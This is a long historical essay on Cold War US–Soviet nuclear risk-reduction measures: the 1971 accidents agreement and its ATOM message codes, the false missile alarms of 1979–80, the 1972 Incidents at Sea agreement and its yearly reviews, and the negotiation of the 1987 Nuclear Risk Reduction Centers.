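| ATOM 444 | A failed launch of a missile with no nuclear weapon, which has strayed or may stray abroad | Details will follow | Information, as it thinks necessary |
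| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender might misread the receiver's actions | A request for urgent clarification and a promise of more information | Appropriate information, urgently |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the receiver might misread the sender's actions | Details will follow | Information, as it thinks necessary |

The protocol saved typing and also filled a gap in the agreement. Article 4 covers planned launches but not a test missile that veers off course, and ATOM 444 covers that case. The launching side still decides whether the other side could misinterpret the flight and whether to send a message.

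The protocol also created a duty to answer. Under the 1971 articles, a government that received an alarming notification did not have to reply. Since 1977, a government that receives one of the three requests for clarification has had to respond urgently with whatever appropriate information it has. The word "appropriate" allows a government to withhold some information, but ignoring the request would be a breach.

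### An unidentified object on a radar screen

If an American warning radar picks up an object rising over the Arctic and the operators cannot identify it, the duty to report under Article 3 applies. It ends if they identify the object. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which officers quickly recognized as false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Had the agreement existed then, the United States would not have had to notify Moscow once it knew the echoes came from the moon.

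If the object remains unidentified, someone must decide whether it could create a risk of nuclear war, and the agreement lists no factors to consider. A single object on a quiet day, with no sign of a launch from other sensors, probably would not meet this test, while several objects heading for Washington during a crisis clearly would. Most real cases would fall between these two, and the officers would have minutes to decide.

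The agreement does not name the official who decides whether to report. The Pentagon needed the president's approval for any message on the Hotline, so a president who had just heard that missiles might be coming would also have to approve a message to the country that might have fired them. If he agreed, the Pentagon terminal would send the code ATOM 222. The operators in Moscow would look up the full text and learn that American warning systems had detected unidentified objects, that Washington considered the situation dangerous, and that it wanted an urgent explanation.

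Soviet officials would then have to check their test ranges and submarines. If one of their test missiles had gone astray, they could say so, though they should already have been considering sending their own ATOM 444. If they replied that they knew of no launch, that answer would be harder to use, because an attacker would say the same.

The time available depends mostly on where a missile is launched. According to the National Security Archive, the warning systems of the period gave about 15 minutes by radar, or 25 to 30 by satellite, for land-based missiles, and perhaps three to seven minutes for missiles from submarines near the American coast. A code might save some of the five minutes that the Pentagon allowed for a short message, but the president would still have to decide, and officials in Moscow would have to find out what had happened and reply. The two governments might just manage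 this while a land-based missile was in flight, but not if a submarine launched one close to shore.

The first message could be useful even if no answer came in time, because Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing to take off would at least have an explanation other than a planned attack.

If Washington sent nothing, it would be in breach only if the detection had been serious enough.

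### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Something similar happened on 3 October 1979. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A warning system had reported a missile launched from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. It was a false alarm, but according to the National Security Archive, Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to spend the remaining four or five minutes. The event clearly fit Article 3, but it left almost no time to act.

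A more famous alarm followed on 9 November, when software that simulated a Soviet missile attack got into the live warning display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. The false attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off, although the president was not on board.

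The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed NATO allies, said that all commands had identified the data as false in less than six minutes. It also said that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found this to be wrong, according to the National Security Archive. The archive also links this alarm to a story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, later CIA director. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was woken at night and told that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang to say that other systems showed nothing. The passage the archive quotes gives no date, so the story may be about a different alarm.

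News of the incident had leaked to the American press, and Moscow based its complaint on those reports. Dobrynin brought an oral message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to the Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance. Vance (1979) dated the visit 13 November in his report to Carter, though some later accounts give the 14th. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or the Secretary of Defense.

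Brezhnev did not mention the 1971 agreement or accuse the United States of failing to notify him, though such an accusation would have made his complaint much stronger. Perhaps his advisers thought that Article 3 did not apply, or did not want Washington to ask about Soviet false alarms in return. His message does not directly support either explanation.

Whether the United States owed Moscow a report is a close question. Article 3 refers to warning systems detecting unidentified objects, but on 9 November no sensor had detected anything, and a computer was displaying an exercise. A fault inside a country's own computer isn't obviously "interference" either. On the other hand, for a few minutes officers saw an apparent attack they had not yet explained, which is the situation the article was meant for. NORAD briefers later told Senator Gary Hart that officials had thought a false warning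 very probable almost from the start, so Washington could also have argued that the alarm never reached the threshold for reporting.

After six minutes even this question was moot, because there was no longer an unidentified object and the agreement contains no duty to report an alarm that has been resolved. A message would then have been a courtesy under Article 5 at most. The omission looks serious, because Moscow could still learn about the alarm from other sources and draw its own conclusions, and it did.

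American officials disagreed about how to answer Brezhnev's message. Odom's *Memorandum From the Military Assistant to the President's Assistant* called it the start of a propaganda campaign. The Soviet news agency TASS was already making the same points in public, and NATO was due to decide in December on new American missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought it unwise to look for hidden motives. In a U.S. Department of State memorandum (1979), he asked whether a similar alarm in the Soviet Union would not worry Washington. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

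Odom had a point about TASS, but a government can exploit an incident and also be frightened by it. Washington chose the harder line, and on 4 December a middle-ranking American official handed the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Moscow answered that its concern had been "profound and natural". The National Security Archive describes no attempt by either government to use Article 7 consultations.

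There were three more alarms the following spring. The first, on 28 May 1980, was minor. On 3 and 6 June, a NORAD computer sent out false reports of a missile attack. Its routine messages gave the number of missiles launched as 000, but it began to replace some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June, bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again. He also warned that an unrelated fault might cause another alert.

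Moscow again asked for an explanation through diplomats, with Dobrynin raising the alerts with the new Secretary of State, Edmund Muskie. Muskie told him that they created no danger of war because people would judge any signal before responding to it. If he was right, no false alarm would ever be serious enough to report, because the officers who catch the error also remove the risk, but this reasoning fails if they miss one.

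Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with an alert of their own. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The agreement does not specifically require a government to explain that it has put its bombers on alert because of a computer fault. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the June alarms, asked their committee to print an unclassified version of their *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), which meant that Soviet officials could get an account of the fault from Congress.

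Neither side appears to have invoked the 1971 agreement over any of these alarms. Brezhnev's text does not mention it, and neither does the National Security Archive's account of the later exchanges. A secret coded message remains possible, because most Hotline traffic is still closed to historians. Such a message is unlikely for 9 November, since Brezhnev's wording suggests he had learned of the alarm from reports.

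### The loss of K-219

On 3 October 1986 an explosion in a missile tube crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. It sank three days later. This time Moscow told Washington about the accident while the submarine was still afloat.

It is unclear whether Moscow sent that message under the 1971 agreement, which did not clearly require one. The explosion involved missile fuel rather than a warhead. Article 2 would apply if the fire might have detonated a nuclear weapon and the incident could have created a risk of war. If Soviet officers were confident that the warheads were safe, only Article 5 applied, and it made a message optional. The case shows that a government could report an embarrassing nuclear accident quickly when it wanted to. But the Soviet Union had good reasons to do so without any agreement. American forces were likely to find a burning submarine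 so close to their coast, and Moscow had been heavily criticized that spring for being slow to disclose the Chernobyl disaster.

### A trigger that each side judges for itself

The main objection to the agreement is that its wording lets the state that would have to make an awkward report decide whether the event was serious enough to require one. That state can nearly always find a reason to say no, and the other side usually lacks the information to disagree. For example, even the American public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012.

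Defenders of such wording usually argue that neither government would have signed anything stricter. The negotiations partly support this. Washington avoided even a hint of joint systems in 1970, and any outside judge of an alarm would have needed access to both countries' warning data. A fixed technical threshold, such as a certain number of objects on a certain course, would have revealed what each side's radars could detect, and might have shown an attacker how to stay below the threshold. A duty to report every alarm would have produced a steady flow of messages about trivial faults, which officers in Moscow might have stopped taking seriously.

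These are good reasons to leave the decision to the state with the alarm while the alarm is still going on, but they are less convincing once it is over. The two governments could have agreed to report, within a few days, any false alarm that had caused aircraft to take off or bomber crews to start their engines. This trigger depends on visible actions and requires little judgment about the risk of war. It would have covered the false alarms of both November 1979 and June 1980. One side might have refused this as well, since it would have meant regularly admitting mistakes, but the declassified record of the talks does not show that anyone proposed it.

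Letting each government judge for itself whether it must report an event also does less harm in some cases than in others. If a government's bomb explodes by accident, it badly wants the other side to know it was an accident, and will probably send ATOM 111 whether or not its lawyers think the event meets the threshold. But a government that discovers a computer fault after six minutes has no obvious reason to admit it. The agreement is therefore most dependable in emergencies where a government would want to send a message anyway, and its main contribution there is to have the words and the channel ready.

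## Rules for warships and aircraft, with a yearly review, 1972

In the 1960s the American and Soviet navies both knew about the incidents between them, because a government can't hide a collision from the other ship's crew as it can sometimes hide a false alarm. INCSEA gave the navies rules for these encounters that both accepted and a regular meeting where officers could raise complaints, neither of which they had before.

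### A game that two navies played

Until about 1960, most dangerous encounters happened in the air. American aircraft flew along Soviet borders, and for a time over Soviet territory, to gather intelligence. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, cite one estimate that the United States lost over 200 airmen in such incidents. They argue that these encounters were still unlikely to spread into a wider conflict, because each involved a few aircraft in a known place and ground controllers were directing the pilots.

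The danger moved to the sea in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Navy, which had mostly stayed near its own coast, began sending ships around the world. Many warships could be close together there, with nobody on land steering them. Soviet captains harassed American carrier groups by aiming weapons at them, shooting flares, blinding crews with searchlights and manoeuvring dangerously, according to a paper by the naval historian David Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). They often did this while the carriers were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A carrier has to hold a steady course to launch aircraft, so a ship that cuts across its path can stop the launch.

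American captains did much the same. Elmo Zumwalt, who became head of the US Navy in 1970, called the encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". He had played it himself in 1962, against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic. He also said that official statements always blamed the Russians although "it took two to play the game". Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet Navy, complained that American aircraft flew low over Soviet ships and shadowed cargo vessels to intimidate their crews.

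Dangerous encounters between US and Soviet ships drew the American public's attention in May 1967. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) describes how the destroyer USS *Walker* was trying to keep Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan from disrupting flights from the carrier USS *Hornet*. On 10 May, the *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer. The US government protested to the Soviet embassy, and the next day a different Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the Navy fire in such cases.

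President Johnson proposed talks instead. Winkler dates the American invitation to 16 April 1968, while the Federation of American Scientists puts it in March. Moscow ignored it, even after a Soviet bomber crashed near the USS *Essex* that May, killing all of the bomber's crew.

### Why Moscow accepted in 1970

Incidents became less frequent from late 1968 through 1969. Redden and Saunders list American statements of concern as one of several reasons. Incidents increased again in 1970, beginning with Okean 70, a Soviet exercise involving more than 200 ships. On 10 November 1970, Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet foreign ministry told Boris Klosson, then the senior American diplomat in Moscow, that the Soviet Union was now ready to talk.

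Klosson had two guesses about the timing. One was that the Soviets were reacting to a collision the previous evening between the British carrier *Ark Royal* and a Soviet destroyer, which killed Soviet sailors. Winkler dismisses this because no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly. Klosson's other guess concerned an American general, Edward Scherrer, whose small plane had strayed from Turkey into Soviet Armenia in bad weather three weeks earlier. The Soviet authorities were about to release him and his companions, and accepting the naval talks might help ease tensions over the affair. Winkler thinks the Scherrer case gave Moscow an occasion to accept but wasn't the reason it did.

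Smith's account, which treats collisions in April 1970 and October 1971 as the turning point, doesn't fit the timing of the talks well. Washington had proposed the talks two years before the earlier collision, and Moscow had accepted almost a year before the later one.

The best clue to Soviet motives, and the nearest thing to direct Soviet testimony, is a conversation at a reception in Leningrad during the first round of talks. Captain Robert Congdon, a member of the American delegation, tried to talk to a young Soviet commander whose hands were shaking. The senior officer who was interpreting took Congdon aside and explained that the Soviet navy had grown so fast it had to choose between retraining older officers from the coastal fleet and promoting young ones who understood the new missile ships. It chose the young ones, and its leaders now worried that some were too immature, or too poor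 at handling a ship, to be trusted near the Americans. Congdon told this story about twenty years later, so the wording is a paraphrase.

The Soviet Union also had more to lose at sea than before. Its merchant fleet had grown from about two million tons of capacity at the end of the Second World War to over thirteen million by the early 1970s, and its navy could not protect all those ships. Henry Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that in the spring of 1972, when the agreement was almost ready to sign, Washington considered harassing Soviet merchant ships on their way to Cuba. By then, Soviet intelligence ships and long-range aircraft were watching American forces much as the Americans watched Soviet forces, and they were just as easy to harass.

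Redden and Saunders think that fear of escalation probably mattered most to both governments, though they concede that there isn't enough evidence to weigh the motives precisely. Winkler adds that the Soviet Navy, long the junior service, stood to gain prestige as the only one with a direct relationship to its American counterpart. That motive didn't depend on fear of war, and it may explain why Soviet admirals later worked so hard to preserve the agreement.

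### Moscow in October, Washington in May

President Nixon ordered a study of the American options in February 1971, with special attention to military and intelligence matters, according to the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971). The first round of talks opened in Moscow that October, the same week the two governments announced that Nixon would visit the Soviet Union the following May.

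John Warner, the civilian Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation, but naval staffs conducted the discussions on both sides. The talks took only two sessions of nine days each. Smith attributes this speed to the naval staffs, who kept to practical questions and avoided political attention. On the drive from the airport, the Soviet hosts also assured the Americans that they would be spared the usual hindrances because the navy was running the visit.

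Naval officers had good reason to do this work themselves. They could agree fairly easily on which manoeuvres were dangerous, since either side might face them, while diplomats would have been more likely to argue about whose ships had a right to be there. But the officers were bound by instructions, and Warner's did not let him discuss encounters between aircraft, which the Soviet side wanted to cover.

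At the end of the Moscow round, the heads of the two delegations signed an understanding *ad referendum*, which had no force until their governments approved it. *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971) shows that it covered all the major American objectives, partly because the Soviet side had agreed to leave the aircraft questions for later. Warner warned that Moscow would not give final approval without a second round and some American concessions on aircraft.

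The United States then had to decide how binding the result should be. Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, asked for a study of the second round and advice on whether the result should be an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between the two governments. The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, and on 25 May Warner and Gorshkov signed an agreement between governments at the Moscow summit. The choice mattered eight years later, when American officials wanted to postpone a review.

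### The argument over fixed distances

The hardest dispute was over whether the agreement should state how close a ship or aircraft could come to the other side's forces. The Soviet delegation wanted a fixed distance, which would have been easy to teach to an inexperienced captain and would have made violations easier to prove.

The Americans refused to set a minimum distance for two reasons, which Winkler sets out in his Naval History and Heritage Command paper. First, American officers needed to get close to Soviet ships at sea to gather intelligence, because those ships were much less accessible than American warships, which made hundreds of port calls abroad and let visitors aboard. Second, the United States was taking part in international talks on the law of the sea and feared that a minimum distance would set a dangerous legal precedent for those talks.

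The Soviet side gave way. The agreement describes how crews must behave but specifies no distances, and the United States promised that the two sides could return to the subject, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States seems to have made a concession in exchange, because the final text covers encounters between aircraft, which Warner had not been free to discuss in October. The declassified memos contain no explicit statement that one concession was made in return for the other.

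Soviet delegations proposed fixed distances again at later reviews, but the Americans never agreed. Their main objection was about collecting intelligence. A fixed distance would also have had drawbacks for safety, since a captain who wanted to intimidate could have come up to the limit and claimed to be within his rights. Some American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal was probably benign and addressed a legitimate concern.

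### What crews must do

INCSEA requires captains to follow the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions in "letter and spirit". It also adds rules for situations merchant ships rarely meet. Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists describe these added rules in similar terms. The right-hand column below is a judgement of how easily one side could prove a violation to the other.

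| Situation | What the crew must do | How easy a violation is to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Two ships close together | Stay well clear to avoid the risk of collision | Easy after a collision, hard after a near miss |
| A ship near the other side's formation | Avoid manoeuvres that hinder the formation | Hard, because the crews may disagree about who was in the way |
| A carrier handling aircraft, or a ship taking on supplies | Stay well clear and leave it free to manoeuvre | Fairly easy if the operation had to stop |
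| A ship watching another | Keep a safe distance and do nothing to embarrass or endanger the other ship | Hard, because watching is allowed |
| A ship passing another | Simulate no attack, launch nothing towards it and shine no lights on its bridge | Fairly easy, especially with photographs |
| An aircraft approaching ships or other aircraft | Use the greatest caution, simulate no attack, perform no aerobatics over ships and drop nothing dangerous near them | Easy for aerobatics, hard for a lack of caution |
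| A formation near busy shipping lanes | Avoid manoeuvring there | Easy |
| An exercise with submerged submarines | Show the international warning signal | Easy |

The rules against simulated attacks address the most frightening way the two navies used to harass each other. If neither navy practises attacks on the other, a crew that sees a weapon turn towards it has more reason to be alarmed, but this should happen much less often.

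Ships in sight of each other must also use agreed signals. Ross (2015) describes a set of flag signals for the two navies. A captain can use them to announce what he is about to do, so the other captain doesn't have to guess from the movement of the bow. Ross also notes that the agreement relies on the commanders' self-control. Most of the rules in the table do too, because phrases like "well clear" and "greatest caution" leave the decision to whoever is on the bridge or in the cockpit.

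Each side must issue its public warnings of dangerous activities, such as live firing, three to five days ahead as a rule.

The agreement has no rules for encounters between submarines. Smith says that the United States insisted on leaving them out. Submarines on both sides were secretly following each other, and a rule about staying clear would have been awkward for a captain trying to stay undetected. Two nuclear submarines could therefore still collide without breaking any rule in INCSEA.

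### From a complaint to the yearly meeting

The review begins with a report from a ship or aircraft whose crew thinks the other side broke a rule. Naval headquarters raises the complaint with the other country's naval attaché, an officer at its embassy, who passes it to his own navy. That navy can then find out what its crew was doing and correct it. Once a year, delegations from the two navies meet in private, alternating between Moscow and Washington, to go through the incidents still in dispute. No outside party judges the disputes and the agreement sets no penalties, so each delegation has to persuade the other.

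*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts the case of the USS *Harlan County*, which went through most of these steps. In the spring of 1980 the Navy sent this landing ship to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises. The United States counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April, and naval officials in Washington protested to the Soviet attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed the protest, on 20 and 26 April.

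The yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and the Pentagon was already thinking of postponing the meeting or moving it to a neutral city. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, now considered a delay of ninety days. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued that if the Americans skipped the review, the Soviets could claim that the US had breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. He added that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, of which the Navy now had eight to raise. Cifrino's view prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow.

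His legal argument would have been much weaker if Washington had chosen an informal understanding between navies in 1972. Hayward could then have postponed the meeting as a matter of courtesy or protocol, but the review was a duty under an agreement between governments, so postponing it had legal consequences.

The Americans showed their displeasure over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by declining the lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their Soviet hosts were hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1979 the Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport, but the year after the Americans declined the entertainment, it was taken to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks themselves stayed cordial.

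Each navy sometimes changed its practices after the other complained. Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". After the Soviets objected to how American fighters flew up alongside their bombers, the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman was describing his own department's work, but he belonged to an administration that had little reason to praise Moscow's conduct.

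The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) faced its most severe test after 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, KAL 007, and killed everyone aboard. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage, and the United States protested through the INCSEA procedure. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* reports that Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviets stopped.

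At the next review, in May 1984, the Soviet officers discussed their conduct openly. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who attended many of the meetings, said the Soviets did everything possible to restore confidence. According to Winkler's Naval History and Heritage Command paper, Soviet delegations were generally willing to admit fault when their ships had broken the rules. A navy can admit mistakes more easily in a closed room, to officers who have made similar ones, than a government can in public. Moscow, by contrast, publicly defended its handling of the airliner for years.

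### The first review and the 1973 protocol

Much of this depended on how the first review went. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side in May 1973, told his officers not to brag, look down on the Russians or try to learn any secrets. He also told them to accept that the Russians might be right and to be completely honest with them.

Weinel promptly broke his last rule. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel told him that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he praised Weinel as an honest man he completely trusted. In Moscow the next year, the Soviet reception committee looked at their watches while they waited for Weinel's bags, which arrived within about four minutes.

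The review also changed the rules. INCSEA protected only military ships and aircraft, which left out the Soviet merchant vessels that Gorshkov had complained about. Talks opened on 14 May, and on 22 May, within a year of the original signing, the two sides signed a protocol in which each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. It took effect the same day, according to the U.S. Department of State. Some accounts say the protocol extended the whole agreement to merchant ships, but the Federation of American Scientists and Pedrozo both describe the narrower promise.

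### How much the incidents declined

Nearly everyone who writes about INCSEA says incidents became rarer, but hardly anyone gives numbers. Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect.

That figure may be right, but it is too poorly documented to support any precise claim about how well the agreement worked. Pedrozo took it from a 2009 article by a retired admiral, Eric McVadon, and gives no count by year. He also doesn't define an incident, and a count of every rude manoeuvre would be much higher than a count of collisions and near misses. It is unclear who counted the incidents and whether the number includes American violations. Pedrozo cites the same article for the *Walker* collisions, which he dates to 1968, a year too late.

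Winkler says that incidents dropped substantially in INCSEA's first ten years, and Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and partly credits INCSEA.

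A decline in incidents after 1972 doesn't prove that INCSEA reduced them. Redden and Saunders found that incidents had fallen in late 1968 and 1969, without any agreement, and then risen again. If McVadon's figure of 100 comes from a bad year like 1970, some of the later fall might have happened without INCSEA. US–Soviet relations were also improving in the early 1970s, which would have made captains on both sides less aggressive.

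Better relations can't be the whole explanation, because they did not last. By 1983 they were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban crisis, yet Lehman was still reporting progress. The episodes in which Soviet behaviour changed after an American complaint, especially those following KAL 007, are probably better evidence for the agreement than the counts.

### The Black Sea, 1988

In February 1988 the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea off Crimea. They were exercising what the US government considered their right of innocent passage, which lets a foreign ship cross a country's territorial waters if it does nothing threatening there. Soviet warships came alongside and deliberately bumped the American ships.

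INCSEA, unsurprisingly, did not prevent this. The agreement applies on and over the high seas, and these ships were inside waters the Soviet Union claimed. No one had lost control or misread a signal. The Americans had sailed there to assert a legal right, and the Soviet captains were trying to push them out. Rules of good seamanship help crews who want to avoid contact, but the Soviet captains made contact deliberately.

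The two governments had to settle the legal question itself, and in September 1989 they signed a joint statement on how to interpret the rules on innocent passage. It said that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage through territorial waters without giving notice or asking permission. This was close to the position Washington had sent the ships to defend. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the statement did not address the older dispute over fixed distances, which continued after the Soviet Union dissolved.

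### Whether it made the two navies less hostile

Pedrozo says that INCSEA "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and ship handling between the two navies for forty years. This is the usual American verdict, and many officers who took part in the reviews share it. Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian of the US Navy, disagrees with the usual interpretation. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* summarizes his view that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic aims than about solving a shared problem, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation" without easing the tension between them.

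The record of the talks supports Zhang on motives. The Americans rejected fixed distances largely to protect their intelligence gathering, and they kept submarines out of the agreement. The Soviet Navy wanted rules for its inexperienced captains, but also the standing that came with American recognition. The confrontation did continue. Eight years after the signing, the *Harlan County* was in the Barents Sea to spy on Soviet exercises, and American officers, for whom the agreement made surveillance safer, used INCSEA to complain that Soviet crews were getting in the way.

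His word "merely" is harder to accept. A ship that watches from a safe distance is still part of a confrontation, but it is much less likely to kill sailors or start a fight than one that aims its guns at a carrier's bridge. The two navies could not end the Cold War and did not claim they could. Zhang's argument is a reason to doubt that a similar agreement would improve relations between two rivals in general. INCSEA worked when both navies wanted to operate near each other without an accident, but in the Black Sea one of them wanted the other to leave.

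## Staffed centres and advance notice of missile launches, 1987 and 1988

Ten years after INCSEA, the Hotline had its operators and the two navies had their yearly review, but neither country had a single institution responsible for reducing the risk of nuclear war. Blechman and Krepon (1986) criticised this gap in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, a report for a Washington research institute. The two centres that opened in 1988 partly filled it. They did much less than the crisis centre that American senators had first proposed, but they soon took on the most precisely worded duty in any of the five agreements, which was to transmit advance notice of missile launches.

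### A war that a third country starts

Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, thought arms control focused too much on a planned Soviet attack and neglected a war that somebody else might start. On 10 March 1981 he wrote to General Richard Ellis, head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Nunn asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union could each tell where a nuclear attack had come from. *Beyond the Hotline*, an article about a study of nuclear crises by William Ury and Richard Smoke, calls the case he had in mind a "disguised third-country attack", one that looks as if it came from the Soviet Union.

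In May 1982, Nunn gave the Senate an unclassified summary of the answer from Ellis's staff. The summary appears in the Congressional Record's *Excerpt From Senate Debate of S. 2248, DOD Authorization for FY 83* (1982). The staff had concluded that both superpowers would have to improve their warning systems dramatically before they could identify such an attacker. They had also found many ways for a small country to deliver a bomb without a missile or a bomber. Nunn expected more than 20 nations to have the industry to build nuclear weapons by the end of the decade.

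Vladimir Semenov had raised a similar danger at SALT in 1970, but the Americans did not want joint systems then. Senator Nunn's amendment to the defence bill now required the Pentagon to study a multinational military centre that would monitor and help contain the use of nuclear weapons by third parties or terrorists. The study was also to cover a US–Soviet forum for sharing information on such weapons, a better Hotline and ways to give each side more warning of an attack. One of Nunn's co-sponsors was John Warner, a Republican senator from Virginia who had signed INCSEA ten years earlier. The Senate accepted the amendment after a short discussion.

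### What the Pentagon feared

Under the amendment, an answer was due by August 1982. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, delivered it on 11 April 1983, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) summarizes it. He supported the fax machines for the Hotline, a separate link between the two militaries, faster lines to the embassies and an agreement to consult after an act of nuclear terrorism. He rejected a multinational centre in a neutral country as infeasible and called a US–Soviet centre premature.

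The Pentagon objected that Soviet officers might use a shared centre to spy or to plant false information, and that the centre might become a "cumbersome, extra layer" that slowed decisions when speed mattered most. It also objected on political grounds that a standing centre would give Moscow an automatic claim to discuss any crisis, even when its involvement would make matters worse. If Soviet troops were threatening a country the United States wanted to protect, for instance, Washington might not want to begin by consulting Soviet officers.

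Weinberger left open the possibility of a centre, but he wanted to run the military link first and learn from it how to make a centre less risky. Moscow showed little enthusiasm for the military link, so he might never get that experience.

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up their own working group, which included Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense. In November 1983 the group recommended a centre in each capital, operating day and night. Each side would post liaison officers to the other's centre, as a first step towards staffing both jointly. Another member of the group, William Perry, had already described two jointly staffed stations. *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, a 1983 Stanford study, discusses this design.

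Joint staffing would let an American officer who heard about an unexplained explosion ask a Soviet colleague in the same room what Moscow knew, without waiting for anyone to encode or translate a message. But the Pentagon worried that the Soviet colleague could also watch how the Americans reacted.

In February 1984 the senators introduced a resolution in favour of the centres. The State Department asked for time to explore the Pentagon's four measures first, but the Senate passed the resolution by 82 votes to 0, according to *Beyond the Hotline*, a Los Angeles Times review of Ury's book. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, attribute some of this momentum to the crises of autumn 1983. These included the destruction of the airliner KAL 007 and a Soviet false alarm on 26 September. A warning system had reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty,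 Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. The airliner's destruction certainly affected opinion in Washington, but the false alarm can't have, because Americans did not learn of it until years later.

### Six days of talks

At the Geneva summit in November 1985, the two sides agreed in one sentence of their joint statement "to study the question" of staffed centres "at the expert level", taking into account what happened in the arms talks (Reagan Library, 1985).

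By then some of the idea's supporters had scaled it down. Blechman, who had been in the senators' working group, and Krepon now recommended that each country staff its own centre. The centres would start as clearing houses for information, including notices that the two governments were already obliged to give each other. Liaison officers from the other side's embassy could visit under escort. Blechman and Krepon thought it unwise to use the centres to settle disputes in a crisis, and wanted to leave that to diplomats and the Hotline. They also warned that Soviet commentators did not understand what the centres were for and distrusted American motives for proposing them.

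Experts met informally in Geneva on 5–6 May and 25 August 1986. Reagan and Gorbachev approved formal negotiations at their Reykjavik meeting in October, which were held on 13 January and 3–4 May 1987, according to the U.S. Department of State. The meetings took about six days in all, although officials on each side must have spent far longer arguing among themselves. Richard Perle, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, and Robert Linhard of the White House staff led the American delegation in the last round, and Ambassador Alexei Obukhov led the Soviet one, according to the Reagan Library (1987). George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in the White House Rose Garden on 15 September 1987.

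The agreement left out most of what the senators had wanted.

| What the senators or their group proposed | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A multinational crisis centre | Dropped after the Pentagon called it infeasible |
| Joint US–Soviet staffing, with liaison officers as a first step | Each government controls and staffs its own centre; both planned to admit liaison officers from the other's embassy |
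| Plans and close contact for nuclear incidents that third parties or terrorists cause | Not in the agreement |
| Information on military activity that the other side might misunderstand | A duty to send notice of certain missile launches; anything else is voluntary |
| A dialogue on nuclear doctrines and forces | Yearly meetings, but only about how the centres function |
| A watch day and night | Kept in practice, though the agreement only requires enough staff for "normal functioning" |

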